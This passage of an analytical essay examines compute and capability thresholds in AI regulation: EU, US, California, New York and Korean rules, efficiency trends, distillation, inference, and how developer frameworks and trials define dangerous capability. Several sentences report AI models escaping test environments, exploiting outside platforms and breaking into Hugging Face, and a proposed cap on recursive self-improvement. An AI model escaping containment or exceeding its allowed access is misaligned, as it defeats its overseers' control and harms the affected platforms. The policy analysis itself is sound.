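| Same order, biological models | More than 10^23 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Same reports | Revoked January 2025 |
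| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Developers publish information about new models and report safety incidents; those with large revenues also publish safety frameworks | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Duties similar to California's | Takes effect January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act decree | At least 10^26 FLOP, with further conditions | Developers assess and reduce risks over the model's lifetime | In force since January 2026 |

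President Biden's order also set a hardware threshold, which Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives as clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second with fast connections between the chips. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, it would need about a month, so the order targeted facilities that could train a covered model fairly quickly.

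The lower line for biological models reflected a worry that a specialised model could be dangerous at a much smaller size. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether the line made sense. Biological design tools take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a line low enough to catch them would cover many laboratories, and there is little research on whether such tools become more capable as compute grows. Pistillo and colleagues add that the lower line left a gap because it covered only models trained "primarily" on biological data. A developer could train a general model on every known protein sequence, stay under the 10^26 line, and avoid the lower line because most of the training data was not biological.

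### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

Both figures date from 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most capable model available. OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's training compute, but researchers estimate it at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The 10^25 figure is roughly half that estimate, and the 10^26 figure is roughly five times that estimate.

Pistillo and colleagues collect the proposals from that year. In April, Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation suggested to a Senate subcommittee that developers report training runs above 10^27 operations. His colleague Jeff Alstott later proposed 10^26 to another subcommittee. Other authors wanted a moratorium above 10^24. The proposed thresholds differed by up to a factor of 1,000, partly because they carried very different duties.

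The recorded reasoning mostly concerns where a threshold would fall relative to existing models. Gillian Hadfield and colleagues, who called for a national registry in July 2023, wanted its threshold set near GPT-4's capabilities and slightly above them. Some others wanted to include models already in use, while others wanted to cover only the next generation, as the executive order did in October. In December, EU negotiators agreed on 10^25, and press reports at the time suggest that an earlier version had been above 10^26.

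Lawmakers turned a qualitative expert judgement into a number by taking GPT-4's estimated compute and choosing the power of ten just below or just above it. The judgement was roughly that models like GPT-4 deserved watching, or that their successors would. This was not the kind of risk calculation described in the previous section. Nobody had a curve linking compute to risk, and Heim and Koessler acknowledge great uncertainty about the danger from models of any given size.

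No known model was above 10^26 when the executive order appeared. That was still true in July 2024, though outside estimates put one model over the lower biological line by then. Some existing models were over the 10^25 line from the start. By July 2024, one developer had officially reported a model available in the EU that was over it (Inflection-2), and outside estimates put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 over it as well. Llama 3.1 405B joined them that month. Pistillo and colleagues count two models over 10^23 in 2017 and more than 200 by 2024.

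When California adopted the 10^26 threshold in September 2025, the largest training runs had probably already passed it, although in 2023 the figure had described a future generation of models. New York and South Korea adopted it later. Governments seem to have copied the figure from one another, as regulators in other industries often did with their risk limits. A shared figure at least spares developers from doing a separate calculation for each government.

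### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler start from the link between compute and capability. Language models learn by predicting the next token, and a model's loss measures the size of its errors. As developers increase training compute, loss falls in a regular way described by formulas called scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to do better at useful tasks, and more capable models can do more harm if they malfunction or somebody misuses them. Each of these steps is only a correlation, and the harm a model does depends heavily on who uses it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

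They defend training compute as a first filter partly because a developer knows its compute budget before training begins, when a regulator can still ask for better security against theft. Compute is also harder to game than a test score. A developer might lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model much less capable, but with a given training method, cutting the compute makes the model worse.

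Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a 10^25 run and about $70 million for a 10^26 run, excluding staff and experiments and assuming a rather low rental price. Universities and most start-ups can't afford the larger sum, so a 10^26 threshold excludes them without a special exemption. This protection will fade as computing gets cheaper. If computation per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, as it did in the data they cite, a 10^26 run will cost about $7 million after seven years.

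Pistillo and colleagues list much the same advantages and also conclude that crossing the threshold should prompt further scrutiny rather than be an end in itself. Heim is an author of both articles, so they are not independent.

Because compute is such a crude measure, Heim and Koessler would mostly use it to trigger light, reversible duties. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly studies the risk at a polluted site more fully when a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. An AI model above the compute threshold would have its capabilities tested, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs.

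Heim and Koessler also advise that, other things being equal, stricter duties should start at a higher compute threshold. Europe and the United States did the reverse. The executive order only required developers to report and set its threshold at 10^26, while the AI Act requires them to reduce risks and secure their models starting at 10^25. Heim and Koessler think the two laws are still mostly consistent with their advice. A European developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the codes of practice that spell out the Act's duties can vary the safeguards with the test results. Without that variation, a model's compute would largely determine its safeguards, which the filter argument doesn't support.

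The argument is also weaker on verification than it looks. Heim and Koessler point out that cloud companies can check how much compute a customer uses without seeing its code or data. Ansari agrees that billing records make this possible today, but only within a single cloud company. The records don't cover what a developer runs on its own chips or how it splits a job between providers. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's activity with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who is trying to hide the training. Chips that securely count their own operations would take up to four years to develop and another four to spread widely.

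Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the United States set up an independent technical check on the figures developers report. The lack of a check hardly matters for Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published enough for anyone to recalculate its training compute. It matters much more when a developer keeps its parameter count and training data secret and reports 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

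## How training compute comes apart from capability

Training compute becomes a less informative measure of a model's capability each year, even when the count is honest and exact. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training, and users can get more capability out of a model without training it further. This happens mainly through four mechanisms: better algorithms, extra computation when people run a model, learning from a stronger model, and post-training, which is the work developers do on a model after the main pre-training run.

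### Better algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. It improves when researchers design better networks, clean up the training data, or balance model size and the amount of data better.

Suppose a capability takes C₀ FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor f each year. After t years it takes C₀/f^t. A tenfold fall means f^t = 10, so

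t = ln 10 / ln f

Suppose the training compute needed to reach a dangerous capability falls tenfold in t years. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP that exactly matched that capability when a law passed would have to drop to 10^25 FLOP after t years to keep matching it.

Published values of f vary widely. The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), a paper by researchers at the research organisation Epoch AI and their co-authors. It examined models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, or fallen roughly threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also from Epoch, put many tests on one scale and estimated about sixfold a year.

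Aaron Scher estimated much faster progress in a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each score on a composite test, he picked out the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with the least compute so far and fitted a line to them. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold each year on the median line, and 60-fold on his own weighted average of the lines.

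| Yearly fall | Estimate | Time for a tenfold fall | Needed after two years, starting from 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Epoch, 2024 | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | Epoch, 2025 | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 16-fold | Scher, median | 0.8 years | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | Scher, weighted average | 0.6 years | 2.8 × 10^22 |

Much of the spread comes from what each estimate includes. Epoch's threefold figure covers pre-training and text prediction. Scher used test scores, which also reflect post-training and distillation, so adding those mechanisms to his figure counts them twice. He also measured how little compute developers need to match a level that someone else has already reached. Followers can copy published methods and train on the leading model's answers, and some tune their models to popular tests. Scher's figures of 16 and 60 come from the same data, so the choice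 of average alone accounts for nearly a factor of four.

The factor f may not have a single value. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Epoch's work implied for 2012 to 2023. Using small-scale experiments and a survey of other research, they accounted for less than 100-fold. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind current language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run. A university lab may therefore have gained far less than the largest companies did.

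The highest rate, 60-fold a year, is hard to believe for frontier abilities. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2025 would take 2.8 × 10^22 in 2027, which is below the level at which the European Commission presumes a model to be general-purpose. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler used, the training run would cost about $20,000. But even at the lowest rate, a threshold would be ten times too high after about two years.

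A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time because a growing number of dangerous models fall below it, while ordinary developers' budgets grow and push harmless models above it.

### Extra computation at the time of use

A trained model often does better if it gets more computation when it runs, a stage called inference. It can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. Developers can also build it into an agent, a program that lets the model use tools, store notes and work for hours.

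Suppose a model finds a working way into a computer system on 5% of attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − 0.95^n, which passes 90% at 45 attempts. Some real attempts fail for the same reasons, so the true chance would be lower. Repeated attempts also help only if the attacker can recognise success. A hacker finds out at once whether an exploit works, whereas somebody growing a virus might wait weeks to learn that the instructions were wrong. Extra inference compute should therefore help attackers more in some fields than in others, and the amount of training compute does not indicate which.

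A training compute total includes none of this. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. If each of the 45 attempts runs to 100,000 tokens, together they take 9 × 10^17 operations, about a ten-millionth of the European Union's training compute threshold.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that makes up the difference through inference. These figures are illustrative, and a hundredfold reduction is surely possible for some tasks but not others. The example still shows how inference weakens the timing argument for compute, because a developer knows the training budget in advance but users decide afterwards how much inference to buy.

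### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation gives a new model (the student) good solutions from a stronger one (the teacher) without the long search that produced them.

In its *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported fine-tuning an existing 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of its much larger R1. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by reinforcement learning, without R1's help. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, and a developer could make more than ten thousand such passes before adding 10^25 FLOP to the model's training total.

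Better algorithms lower the compute needed for an ability over months or years. Distillation can transfer an ability from a model far above the cut-off to one far below it in a single step. As the previous section described, the Commission leaves the teacher's training compute out of the student's total. A strict rule that counted it would cover nearly every small model, because chatbot answers are now all over the public web and nearly every small model has learned a little from some very large one. A drafter would have to say how much a model must learn from a larger one before the rule applies, and nobody has a good measure of that.

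Enforcement would also be difficult. Ansari found a lack of independent checks, and this gap extends to distillation, fine-tuning and training jobs split between places with different reporting rules.

### Post-training

If post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, as Heim and Koessler accept, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP. It would still carry no duties under a 10^26 FLOP cut-off, because its training compute is below that level.

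California's definition of a frontier model, as given on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, partly accounts for improvements made after initial training by including the compute used for the developer's later modifications in the total. But the gain in capability can be disproportionately large compared with the compute added. If fine-tuning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training but makes a model perform as though it had been trained with ten times the compute, the legal total rises by only 1%.

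Developers can also start from a model that someone else paid to train. Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list four ways to stay under a training compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using far more inference compute than is normally economical.

The best-known example of a newer, better model with a smaller training total is GPT-5, for which Epoch concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute than for GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Epoch's explanation was that scaling up post-training on a smaller base model gave OpenAI a better return on its spending than another enormous pre-training run would have. A threshold set between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 and exempted the more capable GPT-5. Regulators can conclude that models need not cross a compute threshold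 in the order in which they become dangerous. OpenAI had published neither total, so the comparison rests on an outside estimate. Epoch also expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, so the example doesn't show that frontier models have stopped needing compute.

### What Anthropic disclosed

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP. If he is right, California's threshold misses most of the new models from one of the companies the state most wanted to cover.

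The statement gives no compute total for any model and doesn't explain how Anthropic counted. Nobody outside the company has verified it. The counting method could easily determine whether a model exceeds the threshold. A model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning is below the threshold if one counts only pre-training, but above it under California's definition. "Most" also refers to the number of models released, so a company that released four small models and two very large ones could truthfully say that most of its models were below the threshold, even though the two large ones would be the main concern.

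McCandlish cited a California review as saying that the 10^26 line had left incidents such as July's break-in at Hugging Face out of scope. He most likely meant *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state's Government Operations Agency wrote with advice from four outside experts. Newsom released it on 18 November, and the announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. McCandlish may instead have meant *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a long study of SB 53 published for the Carnegie Endowment eight days earlier. It counts the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape California's approach for years. The state must also give its legislature a formal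 review of the definition, but that isn't due until 1 January 2027.

Lowering SB 53's compute threshold to 10^25 operations would not by itself have guaranteed a report of the Hugging Face break-in. The law requires reports of critical safety incidents involving frontier models, so the training compute of OpenAI's agents matters. But several parts of its definition of such an incident also require death or bodily injury, and the break-in caused neither.

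### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic's draft federal bill treats models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. McCandlish's disclosure is the most concrete argument for that figure. If a leading developer can build most of a year's models with less than 10^26 FLOP, a federal law that copied California's threshold would miss most of those models from the start. Lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about two years of progress at Epoch's threefold rate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, bases the wider case for federal legislation on the dangers of biological attacks, widespread job losses and loss of human control.

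David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the Trump administration on AI, thinks the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is far too low. In an October post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces, he allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that rich laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small firms and independent developers, so the rule could protect incumbents. The article puts leading models at around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

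That figure is consistent with McCandlish, since a company's largest model can be at 10^27 FLOP while most of its releases are under 10^26. But it doesn't settle whether 10^25 is too low, because a model trained with a hundredth of the compute of the largest run could still be harmful. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today is roughly as capable as one trained with 10^26 two years ago, and lawmakers were already worried about models of that size.

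Sacks's claim that start-ups would "eventually" cross the threshold is better supported. If prices follow the trend that Heim and Koessler cite, the 10^25 FLOP training run they price at $7 million would cost about $2 million in 2028, which many start-ups could afford. Both men's arguments rest on the falling cost of capability, which leaves dangerous models below a high threshold and puts start-ups above a low one.

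The choice of threshold therefore depends on what the law requires of models above it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that lowering the threshold covers 30 more models, three of which each have a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million for each of those three. If the law requires a $1 million round of tests for each model, and the tests find and fix the problem, the cost is $10 million per dangerous model, a tenth of the loss prevented. If it requires $50 million of security for each model, the cost is $500 million per dangerous model, five times the loss prevented. So a 10^25 threshold is easy to defend for testing but hard to defend for security. Lawmakers could also spare small firms by adding a revenue cutoff, as SB 53 does by reserving its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

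Erben and colleagues, whose proposal Ansari describes, recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, which is the American figure, and reviewing it periodically. Other proposals would lower the American threshold to 10^25.

### Hooker's critique and the first-filter reply

Sara Hooker made the best-known scientific case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). At the time she led Cohere For AI, the research arm of the model developer Cohere. She argues that these thresholds are shortsighted because the relationship between training compute and risk keeps changing and more compute does not always mean more risk.

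Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) turns her essay into advice for policymakers. Doctors can use a cut-off for low birth weight, and aviation authorities can use one for the risk of hitting obstacles near airports, because good evidence ties those quantities directly to harm. No such evidence exists for training compute. Removing duplicates from the training data or using a better design can improve a model without extra compute. The danger also depends on the data, the setting in which people use the model and the developer's safety work, as well as on what the model can do.

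Cohere sells models and would have to comply with rules on them, which is a reason to check its evidence, and some of that evidence is weaker than it looks. The company points out that Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion, so by the 6 × P × D formula, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24. Falcon therefore has more than twenty times as many parameters but took only about five times as much compute. Cohere also says that Google used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in images in 2012, and that a year later another team did it with two cores and four graphics chips. Graphics chips do far more operations per second, so the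 saving in operations must have been much smaller than the saving in hardware.

A fivefold gap still supports Hooker's main point, especially since Llama 3 8B came out only about seven months after Falcon 180B. Taken alone, that pair would imply that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 15-fold a year, though it may just mean that Falcon was inefficient for its time. Her critique is weaker where Cohere uses it to suggest that extra compute may not add capability. Researchers have found some tasks on which larger models do worse, but with a given method, more compute generally helps.

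Supporters of compute thresholds reply that they want to use them only as a first filter, a role that Bommasani and colleagues would also accept. On this view, it doesn't matter much that compute is a poor guide to danger, because nobody relies on it for the final decision.

If a compute threshold decides which models are tested, the tests cannot catch the dangerous models below it. Suppose six of ten dangerous models fall below the threshold. If the tests detect 95% of the dangerous models above it, they find 3.8 of the ten on average. Perfect tests would raise that only to four, so a legislature could spend heavily on better evaluations and gain almost nothing. Lowering the threshold so that it misses only one dangerous model would raise the average to about 8.6 with the same tests.

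The models that never reach the filter are also not a random sample. They include distilled models, models that rely on heavy inference and, apparently, most of the Claude models from one year. SB 53 seems to leave this problem for later. One of its findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), is that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be needed.

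One fix is to apply the compute threshold to companies, so that once a developer has trained any model above it, all the developer's models could fall under the testing duty. This would cover the smaller models of the big laboratories at little administrative cost, since those companies already have testing staff. It would miss a small firm that had distilled another company's model. To cover that firm, a regulator needs a second trigger for testing that doesn't depend on compute, such as a high score on an inexpensive public benchmark. The argument that the compute threshold is only a first filter holds if the law includes such a trigger. Otherwise, models below the threshold are excluded without any further check.

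### Rules for inference

Most duties so far apply to training. Ansari finds that the EU's threshold, the revoked American executive order and Britain's non-binding approach do not address inference. The Commission does count the inference a developer uses to make private training data, but not the inference users run on the finished model. Ansari would keep training thresholds as an early screen and add controls on use.

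It is hard to see what a second cut-off, for inference compute, should count. A popular chatbot with 100 billion parameters that produces 10^14 tokens in a year uses 2 × 10^25 operations, mostly for everyday requests such as emails and recipes. The 45 break-in attempts in the earlier example used 9 × 10^17. A limit on a service's total compute would single out popular services, and a limit low enough to stop the attack would also stop a company from using a model to tidy up its software.

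*Beyond Training* accordingly rates twenty other controls, which monitor inference, verify claims about it or enforce limits on it, and finds that the technology needed for fifteen is already in commercial use. This rating means only that a major provider runs the underlying technology, and it assumes that the provider cooperates and that users have modest skill. None of the twenty is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove the controls built into it, although controls on the hosting platform may survive. The ratings are also mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five.

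Cloud companies could check who their customers are, as banks do. This is fairly simple for training, because few customers rent thousands of chips for months. It is harder for inference, which consists of many small requests, many of them sent by software, and an attacker can spread the work over many accounts. To detect this, a provider would have to read what people ask, which is much more intrusive than recording how many chips they rented. If people run a downloaded model on their own machines, there is no provider to monitor its use.

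California's November recommendations are narrower and would regulate inference for one purpose. They would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes the cap as a limit on how much computing power a company may use to have AI systems do AI research. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). None of this was law when the recommendations came out, and the legislature was not due back until 7 December.

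Tying the limit to a purpose would exclude a chatbot's ordinary traffic, such as emails and recipes, but it makes the accounting harder. If a researcher asks a model to fix a bug in the training code, somebody has to decide whether that is AI research by an AI system or a person using a tool. Companies would make these decisions about work on their own chips, for which no cloud provider has billing records.

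A fixed cap would also become less effective over time. If the computation needed for a given piece of research falls to a third each year, the same cap allows three times as much automated research the next year. Much of the automated researchers' work would be finding ways to do more with less computation, so the more they succeeded, the faster the cap would lose its effect.

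## Turning a described capability into a test

Lawmakers who distrust compute thresholds can base duties on what a model can do instead. Experts have already described the abilities that worry them, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. Nobody can measure such an ability directly, so someone has to choose tasks that represent it and decide what score triggers the duties.

### From a scenario to a score

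The test designer starts with a harm scenario and looks for the bottleneck that stops people from carrying it out today. The designer then names the capability that would remove the bottleneck, chooses tasks that stand in for that capability, and sets a passing score. Each step needs a different kind of expert judgement.

Suppose a person with basic scientific training tries to make a known virus and start an epidemic. Specialists in terrorism and public health judge how likely anyone is to try and how many people might die. The choice of attacker affects what to test. A state weapons programme already employs virologists, so a test of how much a model helps beginners would reveal little about the danger from states.

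People who have done the laboratory work then judge where a beginner would fail. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on when a model needs extra safeguards, divides making a biological threat into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Suppose, using invented figures, that a beginner's chances of completing these five stages are 90%, 40%, 5%, 30% and 30%, which gives about a 0.16% chance of completing them all. A model that made the first stage certain would raise this only to 0.18%, while a model that raised the third stage from 5% to 25% would raise it to 0.81%. If the experts choose the wrong stage to test, the test will measure help that barely changes the overall chance of success.

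If beginners mostly fail at the third stage because they can't tell why their experiments went wrong, the capability to look for is diagnosing failed experiments. People who train laboratory staff have to judge whether good advice would be enough, since a beginner may understand what went wrong and still lack the manual skill to fix it.

The cheapest stand-in for this capability is a written exam, such as the Virology Capabilities Test. Virologists judge which problems are typical and which answers are correct. Someone also has to judge whether a high score means the model would help a real beginner, because exam questions describe the problem clearly and a beginner may leave out an essential detail. A trial in which beginners do the laboratory work avoids the need for that last judgment, but it costs far more.

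Finally, somebody sets the cut-off score. Suppose biology graduates average 25% on the exam and practising virologists average 45%. A regulator who thinks a graduate's help is too dangerous would choose 25%, while one who worries only about expert help would choose 45%. A model that scores 35% would cross only the lower cut-off. Virologists can supply both averages, but how much help is too much is a policy question. Forecasters can inform that decision by estimating the risk at each score, as they did in the cybercrime pilot.

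If the designers are 80% confident in each of the first four judgements, and the judgements are independent, the chance that all four are right is 41%. A test can therefore produce a precise score and still be a poor measure of the danger in the original scenario.

### How developers word their levels

The leading developers have also published capability thresholds. OpenAI has two for each kind of risk it tracks. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and the company must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is far above California's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

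Anthropic calls its chemical and biological thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and the wording below comes from its February 2025 framework.

| Company and level | What the model can do | Numeric part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | None |
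| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a regulated or new biological threat without human help | None |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons | None |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Significantly help attackers make novel weapons | None |
| Google DeepMind, biological and similar weapons | Significantly help an attacker with few resources cause mass casualties | None |
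| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack, without human help | None |
| Google DeepMind, cybersecurity | Significantly help with high-impact attacks | Cuts the attacker's costs at least tenfold |
| OpenAI, AI research, Critical | Do research at a superhuman level, or greatly speed up progress | A new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
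| Anthropic, AI research | Speed up AI progress | Sustained doubling |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | Substantially speed up AI progress | Twice the 2020–2024 rate, given as an example |

Most of the numbers concern the speed of AI research, which companies can compare with records of their own past progress. Anthropic's level is a doubling of the pace of progress, while OpenAI's is completing a step in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, so the same step took about 20 weeks in 2024. An AI system that cut this to ten weeks would reach Anthropic's level, but progress would have to speed up another two and a half times to reach OpenAI's.

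A company can confirm a speed-up only after it has happened, so OpenAI calls its fivefold speed-up criterion a lagging indicator. It treats a superhuman research agent as the leading indicator, but gives no number for "superhuman". Somebody also has to estimate how much of a speed-up is due to AI, because a company that buys twice as many chips may make faster progress with no help from its models.

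The biological thresholds rely on words like "meaningful" and "significantly", but OpenAI sets a precise baseline by measuring a model's help against the tools available in 2021. A developer therefore can't argue that its model adds little because rival chatbots already give the same advice. OpenAI does consider rivals when it decides which safeguards are sufficient. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements without changing the capability threshold, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it announces the change and that it stays more protective than the rival.

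The tests also introduce numbers. OpenAI runs automated evaluations with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance to suggest that a model may have reached a capability level. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then decides whether it has. The committee can ask for further evidence, such as a laboratory study, and uses "holistic judgment" instead of treating the score as final. The company's leadership can accept or reject its recommendation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the framework gives no details of the tests. Outside readers can therefore learn how OpenAI defines High, but not which score would suggest that a model has reached it.

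### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

Some tests can show that a model is probably safe but can't show that it is dangerous. Suppose 20% of new models are dangerous, and that 98% of the dangerous ones and 60% of the harmless ones pass a written virology exam. A model that fails has only a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. A model that passes has a 29% chance, which is not much above the original 20%. The exam can rule out the danger because a model that knows little virology can't coach anyone in it, but many models that know virology may still be bad coaches.

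Other tests can rule danger in but not out. Suppose half of dangerous models can break into a realistic copy of a hospital's network without help, and only 1% of harmless ones can. If a fifth of models are dangerous, one that succeeds has a 93% chance of being dangerous. One that fails still has an 11% chance of being dangerous, since it may have failed only because this network was unusually well defended.

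When a model passes a rule-out test, the developer can say only that it "cannot rule out" the danger. The developer must then run a harder test or add safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. As models improve, nearly all of them will pass the easy rule-out tests, and developers will depend more on tests that can confirm a danger.

A developer can also underestimate a model by testing it badly. OpenAI tries to avoid this by testing versions that hardly ever refuse a request and giving them the best available tools. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to use the model. A model that scores above the cut-off has therefore reached the level, but one that scores below it may still reach the level when other people use it, so a developer that wants to rule out a danger needs the score to be some margin below the cut-off.

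OpenAI went through both stages with its model Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It based this on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and continued testing. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level.

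The definition leaves much to judgement. To meet it, a model must exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or devise and carry out new kinds of attack. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI's research vice-president, Amelia Glaese, as telling reporters that Astra could do this across "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. She may have been paraphrasing the definition. A statute would have to specify how many systems count as "many" and who decides that they are well protected.

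The duties attached to the level were also unsettled. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework after Astra came close to the level, and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI had said in the 2025 version that it expected to update the rules before any model became Critical. But a company that writes its own rules, unlike one bound by a statute, can change what a threshold requires just as its model approaches it.

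Anthropic decided in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but acknowledged in the system card, the safety report published with the model, that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These statements can both be true if the model speeds up work that skilled people could already do but doesn't enable them to make novel weapons. Evaluators can't safely ask anyone to invent a new pathogen, so they have to infer whether a model would enable novel weapons from harmless research tasks and expert opinion.

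### What the laboratory trial could detect

A randomised trial seems to avoid the need for these long inferences. In the Active Site trial, which Hong and colleagues published in 2026, four of the 77 beginners with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

We can estimate how much the result leaves open. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the standard error of the difference is

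√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

The standard error of the difference is about 3.8 percentage points here. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way from the observed difference of −1.4 points, so it runs from about −9 to +6 points. The same calculation for the ratio of the success rates gives an interval from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the models might have made people much less likely to succeed, or nearly three times as likely. Both intervals are rough because there were so few successes.

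The trial is still good evidence against a very large effect. In the earlier example, a government would act if 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it. That 20-point gap is far outside the interval, so the models tested almost certainly did not meet the threshold. If the threshold had instead been a doubling of the success rate, the trial would have been too small to tell whether the models met it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, which is four times as many people in total as took part.

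Researchers can learn more from the same number of people by looking at easier tasks, which more of them complete. Hong and colleagues found that the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. Pooling the tasks produced the estimate of a 1.4-fold improvement, though its interval still included no improvement. Using these results also requires the expert judgement that the trial was supposed to avoid, because someone must decide how much a gain on one step would help a person who has to complete every step.

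The results apply to the models of mid-2025, so a regulator can't use them to clear a model released a year later. The regulator also can't order a new eight-week trial with hundreds of people every time a developer updates a model. Running such trials occasionally and using them to calibrate a cheap written test would be more practical. If later models score much higher on the written test than the models in the trial did, the earlier result is no longer reassuring and another trial is needed.

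### Capability criteria in European law

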